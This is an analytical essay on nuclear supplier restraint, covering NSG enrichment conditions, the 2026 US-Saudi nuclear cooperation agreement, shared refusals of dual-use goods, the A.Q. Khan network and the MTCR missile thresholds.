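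West Germany's larger agreement with Brazil, signed in June 1975, covered up to eight reactors, a pilot reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant that used a new jet-nozzle process, all for a country outside the NPT. Vice President Walter Mondale raised the agreement in Bonn in January 1977, within days of taking office, but Chancellor Helmut Schmidt would not break a signed contract.

The United States made more progress on future sales. On 16 December 1976 the French government announced that it would authorise no more exports of reprocessing plants until further notice. West Germany made a similar announcement in June 1977. Neither announcement cancelled existing contracts or applied to enrichment.

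These declarations come closer than most to passing the test for a restraint norm. Buyers had asked, and the sales were attractive, but it is harder to show that each government refused because it expected the other to do the same. The order of events fits that explanation, since German firms would have won the business if France alone had refused, and the German declaration removed that risk six months later. But American pressure on both governments could also explain this sequence.

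The declarations did not stop Pakistan or Brazil from pursuing enrichment. Pakistan used centrifuge designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, had copied while working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. No exporter had applied for a licence. In Brazil, the jet-nozzle process never worked commercially, and the navy developed centrifuges in a separate, uninspected programme.

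### "Exercise restraint"

The suppliers' guidelines, which the IAEA published in February 1978, asked them to "exercise restraint" in transferring sensitive facilities, technology and weapons-usable materials. The guidelines did not define restraint, so a supplier could take it to mean refusing every buyer, refusing buyers in tense regions, or selling rarely. They set no time limit, named no excluded countries and did not require a supplier to tell the others before it sold. Two other clauses were more specific. Suppliers were to encourage buyers to accept supplier or multinational participation instead of a purely national plant, and a buyer of an enrichment plant was to promise not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent.

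Leaving "restraint" undefined made agreement possible. France and West Germany could accept the clause without repudiating their contracts with Pakistan and Brazil. A ban would have raised the question of how to treat Japan, which had just built a reprocessing plant with French help. It would also have been hard to reconcile with the "inalienable right" in Article IV of the NPT. The undefined term also let each government refuse the buyers it distrusted without publishing a list of them.

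Restraint held fairly well for a quarter of a century. The clearest test came in January 1995, when Russia's atomic energy ministry agreed to negotiate the sale of a centrifuge plant to Iran. President Clinton objected, and in May President Yeltsin dropped the centrifuges but kept the contract for a reactor at Bushehr. Here too the supplier gave way to pressure from another supplier. The norm seems to have worked mainly by giving the United States grounds for complaint that Russia had already accepted. Yeltsin also gave up a small sale to save a large one, and a government with no reactor contract at stake would have found it easier to ignore the complaint.

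### Bush's cut-off and the G8's annual promise

Khan's business showed the limits of restraint among governments. By the end of 2003 investigators had found that his network had sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea through private companies and middlemen. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed replacing the vague clause with a rule that NSG members should refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have "full-scale, functioning" plants.

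Bush's rule was precise, and suppliers could have applied it without judging anyone's intentions. But it would have permanently divided the NPT's parties according to what they had built by 2004. Canada, then the world's largest uranium producer, wanted to keep the option of enriching its own ore. South Africa, which had dismantled its nuclear weapons and was considering enrichment again, objected to a new division between haves and have-nots. Brazil was completing a centrifuge plant and later resisted proposals to make the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's wider inspection agreement, a condition of supply. Since the NSG decides by consensus, any one of them could block Bush's rule.

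The G8, the group of seven large industrial democracies and Russia, adopted a temporary version instead. At its June 2004 summit, its members agreed not to start new transfers of these technologies to additional states for one year, and they renewed the pledge annually. The pledge was informal, and its one-year limit probably made it easier for Canada to agree, because Canada gave up a year's sales but kept its position in the NSG talks.

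By 2008 the United States had stopped insisting on a cut-off and accepted criteria that any state could in principle meet, an approach France had favoured. G8 members, who had promised to refuse new buyers altogether, now said they would supply enrichment plants only under conditions that prevented the buyer from copying them. In November 2008 the NSG produced a near-final draft, but it included subjective tests, such as whether a sale would harm regional stability. Turkey objected because a supplier could have used such a test against any country in the Middle East. Brazil and Argentina objected to the Additional Protocol requirement, and South Africa to the ban on copying. G8 members applied the draft among themselves from 2009 while the talks continued.

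### The conditions of 2011

The members agreed in June 2011, and the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011) reproduces the result. Paragraph 6 keeps the old "policy of restraint" and adds that it applies especially where more than one member has refused licences to organisations in the buyer's country. A buyer must meet all six criteria that follow.

The buyer must belong to the NPT and comply fully with it, which rules out India, Israel and Pakistan. It must not be under investigation by the IAEA's Board of Governors for a serious breach of safeguards, or be a state where the agency cannot do its work. This excluded Iran without naming it, though the Board or the UN Security Council can lift this restriction. The third criterion requires the buyer to follow the NSG's guidelines, which means restricting its own exports of the technology, and to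 have reported to the Security Council that it has effective export controls.

The remaining three concern the terms of sale. The buyer must have an agreement with the supplier's government covering peaceful use, permanent safeguards and transfers to third countries. It must also accept agreed standards of physical protection, and commit to IAEA safety standards and the main safety conventions.

Turkey's objection affected the next clause, under which suppliers should consult the buyer to make sure that the plant is for peaceful purposes and may take account of "any relevant factors" at their national discretion. Each government can therefore still apply the subjective tests, although they are no longer in the text.

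Under another clause, a supplier should authorise a transfer only when the buyer has full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", is implementing appropriate safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional system of accounting for nuclear material approved by the agency's Board. The alternative suits Argentina and Brazil, which have inspected each other's nuclear material since the early 1990s through a joint agency, ABACC. The text sets no time limit on it, and neither country had an Additional Protocol fifteen years later.

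The supplier should also consult the other members about the non-proliferation terms of a transfer before it begins. The 1978 guideline on encouraging multinational plants remains in place.

Paragraph 7 adds special rules for enrichment. It drops the 1978 provision that allowed higher enrichment with the supplier's consent, and the buyer should now give a legally binding undertaking not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent. Suppliers should design the plant so that it cannot easily exceed that limit. For technology that had worked on a significant scale by the end of 2008, which includes ordinary centrifuges, suppliers should avoid passing on design and manufacturing knowledge "as far as practicable" and should deliver the plant in a form that the buyer cannot replicate. Under this "black box" condition, the buyer receives enriched uranium from sealed machines but does not learn how to make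 them. The condition does not apply only to developing countries, as Urenco had already accepted comparable limits for its plant in New Mexico.

Companies from several countries may develop newer methods together, but the black box condition applies before they deploy a prototype. Suppliers may propose an arrangement equivalent to that condition if they consult the NSG. Partners in a joint enterprise can still share the technology with each other. A supplier should involve the IAEA in the design before construction starts and confirm that the buyer's security is at least as good as its own.

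Nearly every verb in the two paragraphs is "should", but the text still changed what other suppliers could expect. Under the old clause, a government could sell an enrichment plant to almost anyone and call its policy restrained. After 2011, other suppliers could object to such a sale by pointing to a missing document.

### The gold standard

Meanwhile, in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) undertook not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, and Washington can end cooperation if it does. American officials came to call this the "gold standard". It turned a norm of restraint among sellers into a binding commitment by a buyer, so it applies even if another supplier would have sold the technology. The UAE also had an Additional Protocol, and a South Korean company built its reactors.

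In return, the UAE asked for terms as good as its neighbours'. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026), an agreed minute provides that the UAE's terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of other American agreements in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for consultations on amending its own, but it doesn't automatically gain a right to enrich. Still, the minute shows that the UAE gave up the technology partly on the understanding that its neighbours would have to do the same.

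In a non-binding memorandum of 2008, Saudi Arabia stated its intention to buy nuclear fuel on the international market "as an alternative to the pursuit of enrichment and reprocessing". But by 2019 its energy minister wanted the full nuclear fuel cycle, including enrichment. The Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations all failed to agree terms with Riyadh. Just Security's *How Congress Should Judge a Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* lists three obstacles: enrichment and reprocessing, the Additional Protocol, and the role of American industry.

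### The text of the Saudi agreement

Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the thirty-year agreement on 20 July 2026, and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed it on 22 July. On the day the agreement was announced, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described it as the basis for a decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership.

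Accounts of the agreement's terms conflicted at once. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported in July that an enrichment plant was possible if a joint team found a need for one, and President Trump denied that the kingdom would enrich uranium. Wright had told Fox News the previous November that there was "no enrichment" in the deal, though the Arms Control Association noted that he might have meant only an earlier declaration.

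The administration sent the text to Congress on 24 August. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American advocacy group that opposes the agreement, quotes its enrichment provisions. Uranium supplied under the agreement, or produced with equipment supplied under it, "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a two-year joint study that begins when the agreement takes effect. The study will cover options for enrichment, including technologies that the United States might develop or demonstrate at home and then deploy in Saudi Arabia, and must take account of proliferation risks and the IAEA's ability to apply safeguards. Afterwards the two governments will consult about transferring sensitive facilities and technology. Enrichment could go up to 5 per cent, or up to 20 per cent after a second study.

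Trump's denial is therefore correct only in a narrow sense. The agreement authorises no enrichment when it takes effect, and Washington could refuse its consent after the study. But it sets out a procedure that could lead to a Saudi enrichment plant with American technology, which previous administrations refused to offer. The passage on transfers mentions the "domestic processes required to authorize" them but leaves unclear whether Congress would get another vote.

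Some of the most important terms may be in two classified side letters. Press reports describe an American-built black box plant. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that if the study does not support such a plant, Saudi Arabia could, after ten years, develop enrichment on its own or with another supplier. The published text confirms neither point.

The IAEA would carry out inspections under a separate bilateral safeguards agreement, which it would implement after its Board approves it and before any nuclear cooperation begins. All enrichment, conversion, fuel fabrication and reprocessing under the cooperation agreement must take place at "covered sites". Saudi Arabia must describe each building at these sites, report imports from the United States and give the agency a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. Inspectors can enter a covered site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are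 already there, and can take environmental samples at specific locations.

Saudi Arabia has had full-scope safeguards since 2009, although a protocol for states with little nuclear material suspended most of the procedures until 2024. The safeguards and the bilateral agreement should make it difficult to divert material from a joint plant, but they are much less useful for detecting a secret one. An Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit places with no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and request access to undeclared sites. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the bilateral agreement requires only that the two governments consult the IAEA about next steps. On the Arms Control Association's reading, the agreement would also not cover uranium mining and milling that Saudi Arabia carries out alone.

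### A transfer measured against the 2011 conditions

Signing the agreement does not breach the NSG guidelines, because they apply when a supplier authorises a transfer. If the joint study led to a decision to build a plant, the plant would meet most of the 2011 conditions.

| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| NPT party in full compliance, with no open case of serious breach | Party since 1988. No evidence of a violation, though press reports describe a possible undeclared site |
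| Follows NSG guidelines and has reported on its export controls | Not an NSG member, so it would have to show both |
| Agreement on peaceful use, permanent safeguards and retransfer | The 2026 agreement, which American law requires to cover all of these |
| Physical protection and safety | American law requires the first. Attacks on Saudi infrastructure raise doubts about it |
| Additional Protocol, or a substitute while one is pending | No protocol. Status of the bilateral agreement disputed |
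| Consultation with other NSG members | Due before a transfer begins |
| Limit of 20 per cent | 5 per cent at first, 20 per cent only after a second study |
| No means of copying the plant | Reported, but absent from the published text |

On the more natural reading, a transfer would fail this condition. Washington could argue that the bilateral agreement is an "appropriate" substitute, because the IAEA will implement it and the IAEA Board must approve it. But "pending this" implies that the buyer is on its way to an Additional Protocol, and the agreement does not oblige Saudi Arabia to conclude one. Argentina and Brazil also stretch the meaning of "pending", but their joint agency accounts for all the nuclear material in both countries. The US-Saudi arrangement is not regional and covers only joint sites.

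No one could enforce that conclusion against the United States, just as the other suppliers could not stop China's reactor sales to Pakistan. The administration's public assessment of the agreement's proliferation risks does not discuss the guidelines.

### Influence, competition and precedent

The administration argues that Saudi Arabia will find a partner for its nuclear programme even if the United States declines. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted in KJLH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*, said that without an agreement the kingdom could have turned to China or Russia. As a senator, Rubio had co-written a bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept both an Additional Protocol and the gold standard.

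The United States does face competition for reactor sales. By July 2024 the kingdom had approved bidders from China, France, Russia and South Korea for its first two reactors, and none from the United States. But the argument also requires a rival willing to sell enrichment technology, and there is little evidence of one. Russia and China have cooperated with Saudi Arabia for years without supplying enrichment technology, and the NSG's condition on inspections applies to both. The Arms Control Association adds that Rosatom, the Russian state company, prefers to sell reactors with fuel for life, so a Saudi enrichment plant would cost it business. Neither point rules out a sale, since China has interpreted the guidelines loosely in Pakistan's case. Still, the United States would be giving up its restraint on enrichment to compete for reactor sales.

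A better argument for an American-run black box enrichment plant is that it would give Washington more influence than a wholly Saudi one. Washington would have a say over the enrichment level, keep staff on the site and get early warning of a change in Saudi policy. The NPT allows Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium under full-scope safeguards alone, and no one can make it sign an Additional Protocol. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, has called the inspection provisions satisfactory, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press report. Republican Senator John Cornyn rejected comparisons with Iran and said that inspectors would notice any change in the Saudi programme.

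Critics doubt that the advantages would last. Saudi Arabia could seize the plant after a quarrel, or an enemy could attack it, and the regulator would need technical information that might help Saudi engineers build their own plant. These risks are more serious than they would be elsewhere because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said the kingdom would acquire a bomb if Iran did. Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told the Associated Press that the agreement was "a revolutionary new approach" to non-proliferation (Altoona Mirror, 2026). He meant that Washington was prepared, at least in theory, to transfer highly sensitive technology without asking for the best inspections available.

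The United States pressed for the 2011 conditions, so if it sells without an Additional Protocol, it will have little basis for objecting when Russia or China does the same. This seems to me the most serious problem with the policy, because the harm doesn't depend on whether Saudi Arabia ever wants a bomb.

### Ninety days in Congress

American law discourages agreements without an Additional Protocol but does not forbid them. A 2020 provision requires the President to justify such an agreement in a report to Congress, and the administration submitted one in November 2025. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, objected that the report's proposed verification would apply only where sensitive US-Saudi cooperation took place.

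The ninety-day review began on 14 September, when the Senate returned from its recess. House Democrats led by Gregory Meeks introduced a resolution of disapproval that week, and Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey followed with their own on 15 October. The administration refused a request from sixteen Democratic senators and two Republicans to declassify the side letters. JNS's *House Dems introduce resolution to disapprove Saudi nuclear deal* quotes their complaint that they knew of no precedent for withholding such documents.

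In early December the Senate was still preparing to vote, and congressional aides expected a close result. John Kennedy, one of the two Republicans, had told Semafor in July that he was not "uncomfortable" with the agreement (*Democrats prepare to resist Saudi nuclear deal*), but by December he was calling Saudi Arabia's peaceful intentions "an adorable thought". A Senate majority could not block the deal alone. Merkley conceded that the House would not vote in time, and Trump could veto a resolution even if both chambers passed it. Congress has never passed a resolution disapproving civil nuclear cooperation, according to Reuters' *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*.

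The Jewish Telegraphic Agency puts the end of the review at 13 December and the Associated Press at 14 December. The agreement does not take effect until the governments exchange diplomatic notes, which gives Trump a way to insist on a demand missing from the text. He has said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords and so recognising Israel. Saudi Arabia's official position is that it will do so only with the creation of a Palestinian state. The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* reports that Merkley and Markey have promised to seek further restrictions when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

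### The next buyers

The UAE has the clearest claim to better terms. A Congressional Research Service report of November 2026, quoted by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, says the UAE could invoke its minute and ask to amend its agreement. It adds that the UAE's agreement contains no list of qualified suppliers and no bilateral safeguards agreement, so the Saudi terms are not more favourable in every respect. An American negotiator could offer the UAE the whole Saudi package or nothing, and the UAE might accept because the package would include a route to enrichment.

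South Korea has been asking to enrich and reprocess for longer. Its 2015 agreement with the United States requires American consent to enrich uranium supplied under it, and created a joint commission through which the two governments could agree to enrichment below 20 per cent. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the Trump administration went further and said it supported "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to that agreement and American law. It gave this support in principle, without consenting to a particular plant, and left the location and size of any plant and the source of its technology to later talks.

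South Korea would have little difficulty meeting the 2011 conditions. It belongs to the NPT and the NSG, and it has had an Additional Protocol in force since 2004. The main obstacle is a 1992 declaration, separate from the guidelines, in which the two Koreas promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea has since built both. Under the unwritten policy of 1976, Washington stopped South Korea from buying a pilot plant because of what an ally in a dangerous region might do with it. The written criteria contain no such test, so a supplier that still has that worry must rely on its national discretion.

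## Nuclear dual-use goods: refusals shared among suppliers

The 2011 conditions apply when a buyer asks for an enrichment plant. In the 1980s Iraq instead bought ordinary industrial goods and began building the equipment itself. The 2005 version of the NSG's own history, circulated by the IAEA, explains that Iraq put much of its effort into buying dual-use items not covered by the guidelines and using them to make items on the trigger list. The current version, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), keeps the passage but refers to Iraq only as "one state party to the NPT".

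Suppliers could not treat dual-use goods like reactors, because a lathe or a vacuum furnace contains no nuclear material to inspect, and inspectors cannot monitor every car factory that buys one. A licensing officer has to judge whether the buyer will use the machine as it claims, and careful officers in different countries may disagree.

As with China's reactors in Pakistan, a licence requirement did little to stop a sale the government wanted. British machine tools already needed export licences in the late 1980s, but ministers approved exports to Iraq by Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-owned company in Coventry, although intelligence reports linked its lathes to arms factories. Prosecutors later charged three of its managers with deceiving the licensing office. The trial collapsed in November 1992, after Alan Clark, a former trade minister, gave evidence that undermined the claim that the company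 had misled the government.

### The working group of 1991 and 1992

In March 1991 the NSG set up a working group on dual-use goods under an American official, Carlton Thorne. Thorne, quoted by Stewart, later argued that governments had known about the problem before the Gulf War, and that the war mainly helped them agree quickly. The record supports him, since members had discussed "grey area" goods in the 1970s, and in 1990 a committee of the NPT's review conference had asked for consultations on items such as tritium, a form of hydrogen used in both warheads and luminous signs.

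British negotiators doubted that a common list and guidelines would keep goods from the countries they had in mind. NonPro Archive, an online collection of declassified documents, summarises their statement in *Pages 54-57 from FCO 177-96* (2023). The negotiators suggested that suppliers also agree, in a memorandum or an exchange of letters, to consult each other, share information and give notice of refusals. They wanted the goods to move freely within the European single market after 1992, which would be safe only if every member state applied the same controls to exports leaving the market.

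Another British letter, in NonPro Archive's *Pages 77-82 from FCO 177-102* (2023), proposed publishing the new guidelines as the second part of the existing IAEA document. The NSG did so, but it never created the secretariat the letter also discussed. According to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the NSG's papers and the United States runs the group's information-sharing system.

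The nuclear-weapon states had their own interests to protect. Stewart found that the British Ministry of Defence feared other members would apply the guidelines to exports to Britain, making it harder to buy goods for British warheads. The most explicit ban in the final text covers use in a non-nuclear-weapon state, and a looser clause covers any destination.

The working group settled its draft at Interlaken, Switzerland, in January 1992. The list had more than sixty items, fewer than the Ministry of Defence wanted, according to NonPro Archive's *Pages 262-264 from DEFE 70-2838* (2023). The same file records that the German government expected to need more staff. According to a letter in NonPro Archive's *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695*, 27 nations supported the draft, and members could block unwanted governments from joining. The letter requested the support of two ministers, one of whom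 was Alan Clark.

The members exchanged notes on 3 April 1992, promising to follow the guidelines, the list and a memorandum of understanding. The American Society of International Law, which reprinted the memorandum, recorded that Russia's note followed on 16 June.

### What the licensing officer has to judge

Part 2 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines does not make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale. Under the current text, *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), suppliers should refuse to transfer a listed item if it is for a nuclear explosive or an uninspected fuel-cycle plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state. They should also refuse if there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to such a use or to nuclear terrorism.

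Officials should consider whether the buyer's country belongs to the NPT and has full-scope safeguards, whether the item suits the stated use and the use suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has purchased goods illegally before. They should also consider earlier refusals. Before approving a sale, they should obtain the end-user's statement of purpose and location and an assurance against nuclear misuse. If the country does not follow the guidelines, they should also secure the right to consent to re-exports. An American exporter doesn't need a section 123 agreement for such a sale (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

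Unlike the trigger list, which gives examples, the dual-use list is definitive. Its drafters tried to include only items that are "significant" and "controllable". The entries can be very precise. For example, anyone testing a machine tool's accuracy must keep the tool at a constant temperature for twelve hours beforehand and use instruments at least four times as accurate as the tool. The text is much vaguer about spare parts, for which governments "continue to seek a workable definition".

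Members also adopt changes to the list at different speeds. They agreed on revisions in June 2019 and June 2022 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes*), but the American rule took effect only on 18 August 2023 (Mondaq's *BIS Promulgates CCL Changes Based on Nuclear Supplier Group Commitments*). The Canadian nuclear regulator describes the understanding among members as "best efforts" to act as soon as practicable (CNSC's *Proposal to Amend the Nuclear Non-proliferation Import and Export Control Regulations*). Until all members have acted, one may refuse a licence for goods that another lets companies export without one.

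### A machine tool refused in country A

Suppose a trading company orders a five-axis milling machine from a manufacturer in country A and says it will use the machine to repair pumps. The trading company's country has an uninspected enrichment programme. A's licensing office concludes that pump repair does not need such an accurate machine and refuses the licence. It then sends the other NSG members a confidential denial notification, which has to identify the machine and the buyer to be useful.

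The buyer tries a manufacturer in country B, also an NSG member. When the manufacturer applies for a licence, B's officials check the order against the notices they have received and find A's. Under the 1992 procedures, B should not approve the sale without first consulting A. During the consultation, A may supply facts missing from the application, such as that the trading company shares an address with a weapons laboratory. B then decides for itself whether to refuse the sale, approve it with conditions, or approve it over A's objection.

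The no-undercut rule is therefore weaker than its name suggests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, explains that members share refusals so that others "can also deny" the request; the others may also approve it. The rule is still stricter than that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a broader export-control group, whose members need only report such a sale after approving it. Consultation lets A learn of the sale before it takes place, which reduces the advantage of secrecy in the supplier game.

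B must also recognise the order as essentially identical to the one A refused. The published guidelines do not define that phrase or state how long a refusal stands, although the Nuclear Suppliers Group refers to "active" notifications in its rules on enrichment, which implies that they can lapse. European Union law, which binds 27 of the 48 members, treats two transactions as essentially identical if the goods have essentially the same technical characteristics and the end-user or consignee is the same. Under the same law, governments must review a refusal within three years and revoke, amend or renew it, and an unrevoked refusal stays valid. A member state that approves the sale after consulting must inform the other member states and the European Commission, and explain why.

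Outside the EU, if government A refuses a sale and government B then approves it without consulting A, B has broken a political promise but no law. The published texts set no penalty, and B could block a collective rebuke, as China could over its reactor sales. A can protest or stop sharing intelligence with B. But A's manufacturer has lost the order and the buyer has the machine, so A will find it harder to justify refusing the next sale.

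The rule helps only if licensing offices refuse dangerous orders in the first place. Say that five countries make a suitable machine, the buyer tries them one after another, and each office has an independent 60 per cent chance of refusing. Without notices, the chance that all five refuse is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, so the buyer succeeds 92 per cent of the time. Now suppose that news of the first refusal raises the chance of refusal in each remaining country to 95 per cent. The buyer fails with probability

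0.6 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.49,

and succeeds about 51 per cent of the time. Most of that remaining risk comes from the first office, which approves the order 40 per cent of the time before there is any refusal to share. If the buyer starts in a country that refuses only one such order in five, its chance of success rises to about 84 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why Germany's plans to hire staff mattered as much as the memorandum.

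The notices also have to arrive in time. If B issues its licence before A's notice arrives, the buyer gets the machine even though B has not broken the rule. Stewart found that by April 1994 members were already worried about delays in circulating the notices, which led to a move towards a computerised system.

### Goods below the threshold

After being refused twice, the buyer might order a slightly less accurate machine that is not on the list. Until 2004, Part 2 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines had no clause covering such an order. Several governments already had their own catch-all controls, and that year the members added one to the guidelines. Under it, national law should require a licence for unlisted goods that "are or may be intended" for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity.

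The clause does not mention uninspected fuel-cycle plants, although the rules for listed goods do. If the buyer wants the machine for a secret enrichment plant, officials relying on the clause alone would have to connect the plant with a weapon. A government can go further in its own law, as the United States does.

Sharing refusals is also harder for unlisted goods. A refuses a licence because of what it knows about the buyer, but B's manufacturer may see only an order for a machine that normally needs no licence. The manufacturer will not apply for one unless it has its own suspicions or B's government tells it to, so B's officials may never have an application to check against A's notice. B has to warn the manufacturer before the machine leaves. Members are only "encouraged" to share information on catch-all refusals, even though these are the cases in which the other government is least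 likely to learn of the order by itself.

### Two tests from A.Q. Khan

Pakistan's purchases in the 1970s showed the gaps in export controls before suppliers had a shared list. By 1976 the British government had learned that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, which control electric motors in lifts and many other machines. High-frequency models can also drive centrifuges. In October 1978 the government decided to control inverter exports, although an official at the Department of Trade doubted that this would work and worried about its effect on other trade.

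Britain also had to persuade its competitors. According to Stewart, it approached five countries it believed made suitable inverters and six more it thought might be able to. It avoided the Soviet Union, partly because it feared giving Moscow an opening in Pakistan. The NSG had stopped meeting, so diplomats had to persuade each government separately. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, the year Britain decided on its own control.

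By the late 1990s, the NSG's dual-use list covered both inverters and machine tools. Khan's network was now selling centrifuge technology as well as buying it, and much of its business took place where exporters did not need a licence. A Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts for Libya, and companies in Dubai handled shipments. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the NSG. The UAE did not pass a comprehensive export-control law until 2007, and Malaysia did not pass one until 2010. Since exporters did not have to apply for licences, there were no refusal notices for other governments to consult.

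But the network also had suppliers and workshops in Germany, Switzerland, South Africa and Turkey, all of which had joined the NSG before the network collapsed. They had controls but failed to enforce them. The Netherlands had missed an earlier chance. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served the summons.

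Pakistan is a harder case, because Khan ran a state laboratory. The government denied authorising his sales, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him in February 2004. Licensing can't restrain an exporter whom the government will not prosecute. Intelligence work did more than licensing to expose the network. In October 2003, Western governments diverted a German-owned ship that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

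### Resolution 1540

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council, which then included Pakistan, unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution binds every UN member to prohibit private groups and individuals from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to enforce that prohibition. States must also account for and protect related materials, police their borders, and control exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-exports, with penalties for violations.

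The resolution thus obliged countries like Malaysia to have controls whether or not they joined a supplier group. Some governments objected to fifteen Council members making law for everyone else. But the Council let each state decide much of the content of its controls. It did not impose the NSG's list, and did not oblige governments to notify one another of refusals or consult before a sale. The committee that monitors the resolution collects reports and helps arrange assistance, but it cannot punish a state that does nothing.

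Under Part 2 of the NSG guidelines, licensing officers should consider the risk that a buyer will pass goods on because its country lacks the effective export and trans-shipment controls identified in Resolution 1540. This gives governments a further incentive to maintain such controls, since neglecting them may make it harder for their own industries to import machine tools.

### What the notices do not show outsiders

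The NSG's 2026 account states that almost all licence refusals by members have concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. The group does not publish how many refusals or consultations there were, or how many sales went ahead over an objection. Even if it did, a low number of refusals would be hard to interpret, because buyers may have given up, licensing offices may approve too much, or members may fail to report refusals. In 2002, US congressional auditors found that over about six years the United States had not reported 27 refusals to the Australia Group, a similar group that covers chemical and biological goods.

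Members have good reasons for secrecy. A notice may reveal an intelligence source, and a buyer who could read the notices would know which of its front companies to abandon. But if B refuses a factory's order because of a mistaken allegation by A, the factory may never learn of the allegation and so have no chance to correct it. Secrecy also prevents the factory's government from finding out whether members treat similar buyers alike.

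The notices also reach unfriendly governments. Russia and Belarus both belong to the NSG, but under BIS rules American officials review applications to send these goods to either country under a policy of denial, with exceptions for civil space cooperation and Russian-made nuclear power plants. An American official deciding how much of the evidence to put in a notice has to assume that Moscow will read it.

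## Missiles and drones: a strong presumption of denial

Under the NSG's dual-use guidelines, a licensing officer weighs each order with no presumption for or against approval. Governments took a firmer approach to missiles. On 16 April 1987 the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), under which officials start from a presumption of denial when a buyer wants a missile big enough to carry a nuclear weapon. The regime now has 35 members. Like the NSG, it is non-binding, works by consensus and leaves licensing to each government.

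### Half a tonne over 300 kilometres

A Pentagon working group proposed the threshold in June 1983. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, reprints an account of how the group chose the numbers. A specialist at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group based the missile range on Korea, the most compact theatre in which it expected such missiles to appear, and allowed for launchers placed well behind the front line.

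Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft able to carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. It also covers their main subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets, and the related software and technology. Satellite launchers count, because the same rocket could carry a warhead. A smaller vehicle that contains a listed engine also falls into Category I, unless the engine can't be removed or copied.

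For these items, the MTCR guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny", whatever the buyer's purpose. A government may approve a sale only on "rare occasions", and must first obtain a binding promise from the buyer's government not to modify, copy or pass on the item without consent. The supplying government must also take responsibility for ensuring the buyer uses the item only as stated, which gives officials a further reason to refuse. But the same paragraph leaves the decision to each government's "sole and sovereign judgement".

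The rule for factories is stricter. Members will not authorise any transfer of Category I production facilities "until further notice". A country that buys a factory, rather than a limited stock of missiles, can keep producing them and become a supplier itself.

Category II contains less sensitive items, including smaller drones with a range of 300 km, propellants, navigation equipment and many parts with civilian uses. Officials review these case by case, considering six factors that include the buyer's missile and space programmes, how much the item would add to them, and the risk of terrorists obtaining it. But a strong presumption of denial applies if a government judges that the buyer intends to use any listed item, or a missile of any size, to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Deborah Ozga (1994), a non-proliferation researcher, dates this rule to January 1993, when the members extended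 the regime from nuclear weapons to chemical and biological ones.

CSIS also describes a no-undercut policy under which all members refuse a sale once one of them has refused it. That would be stricter than the NSG's duty to consult, but the published guidelines commit members only to exchanging relevant information "as necessary and appropriate".

A missile flies further with a lighter load, so officials have to consider what it could do as well as its advertised range. The speed of a rocket when its fuel runs out grows with ln(m₀/m₁), where m₀ is its mass at launch and m₁ its mass without fuel. Over short distances, range grows roughly with the square of that speed. Published estimates give China's M-11 missile a range of 280 km with a payload of 800 kg, which appears to put it below the threshold. Suppose it weighs 3.8 tonnes at launch, including 2.4 tonnes of fuel. If its owner cuts the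 payload to 500 kg, the range becomes

280 × [ln(3.5/1.1) / ln(3.8/1.4)]² ≈ 376 km,

and the missile belongs in Category I. The masses are approximate and the formula ignores air resistance, but the result is far enough above 300 km for this not to matter much. Russia's Iskander-E, which has the same advertised range with 480 kg, stays outside Category I. Loading it to 500 kg would shorten its range, and lightening it to reach 300 km would take the payload further below the limit.

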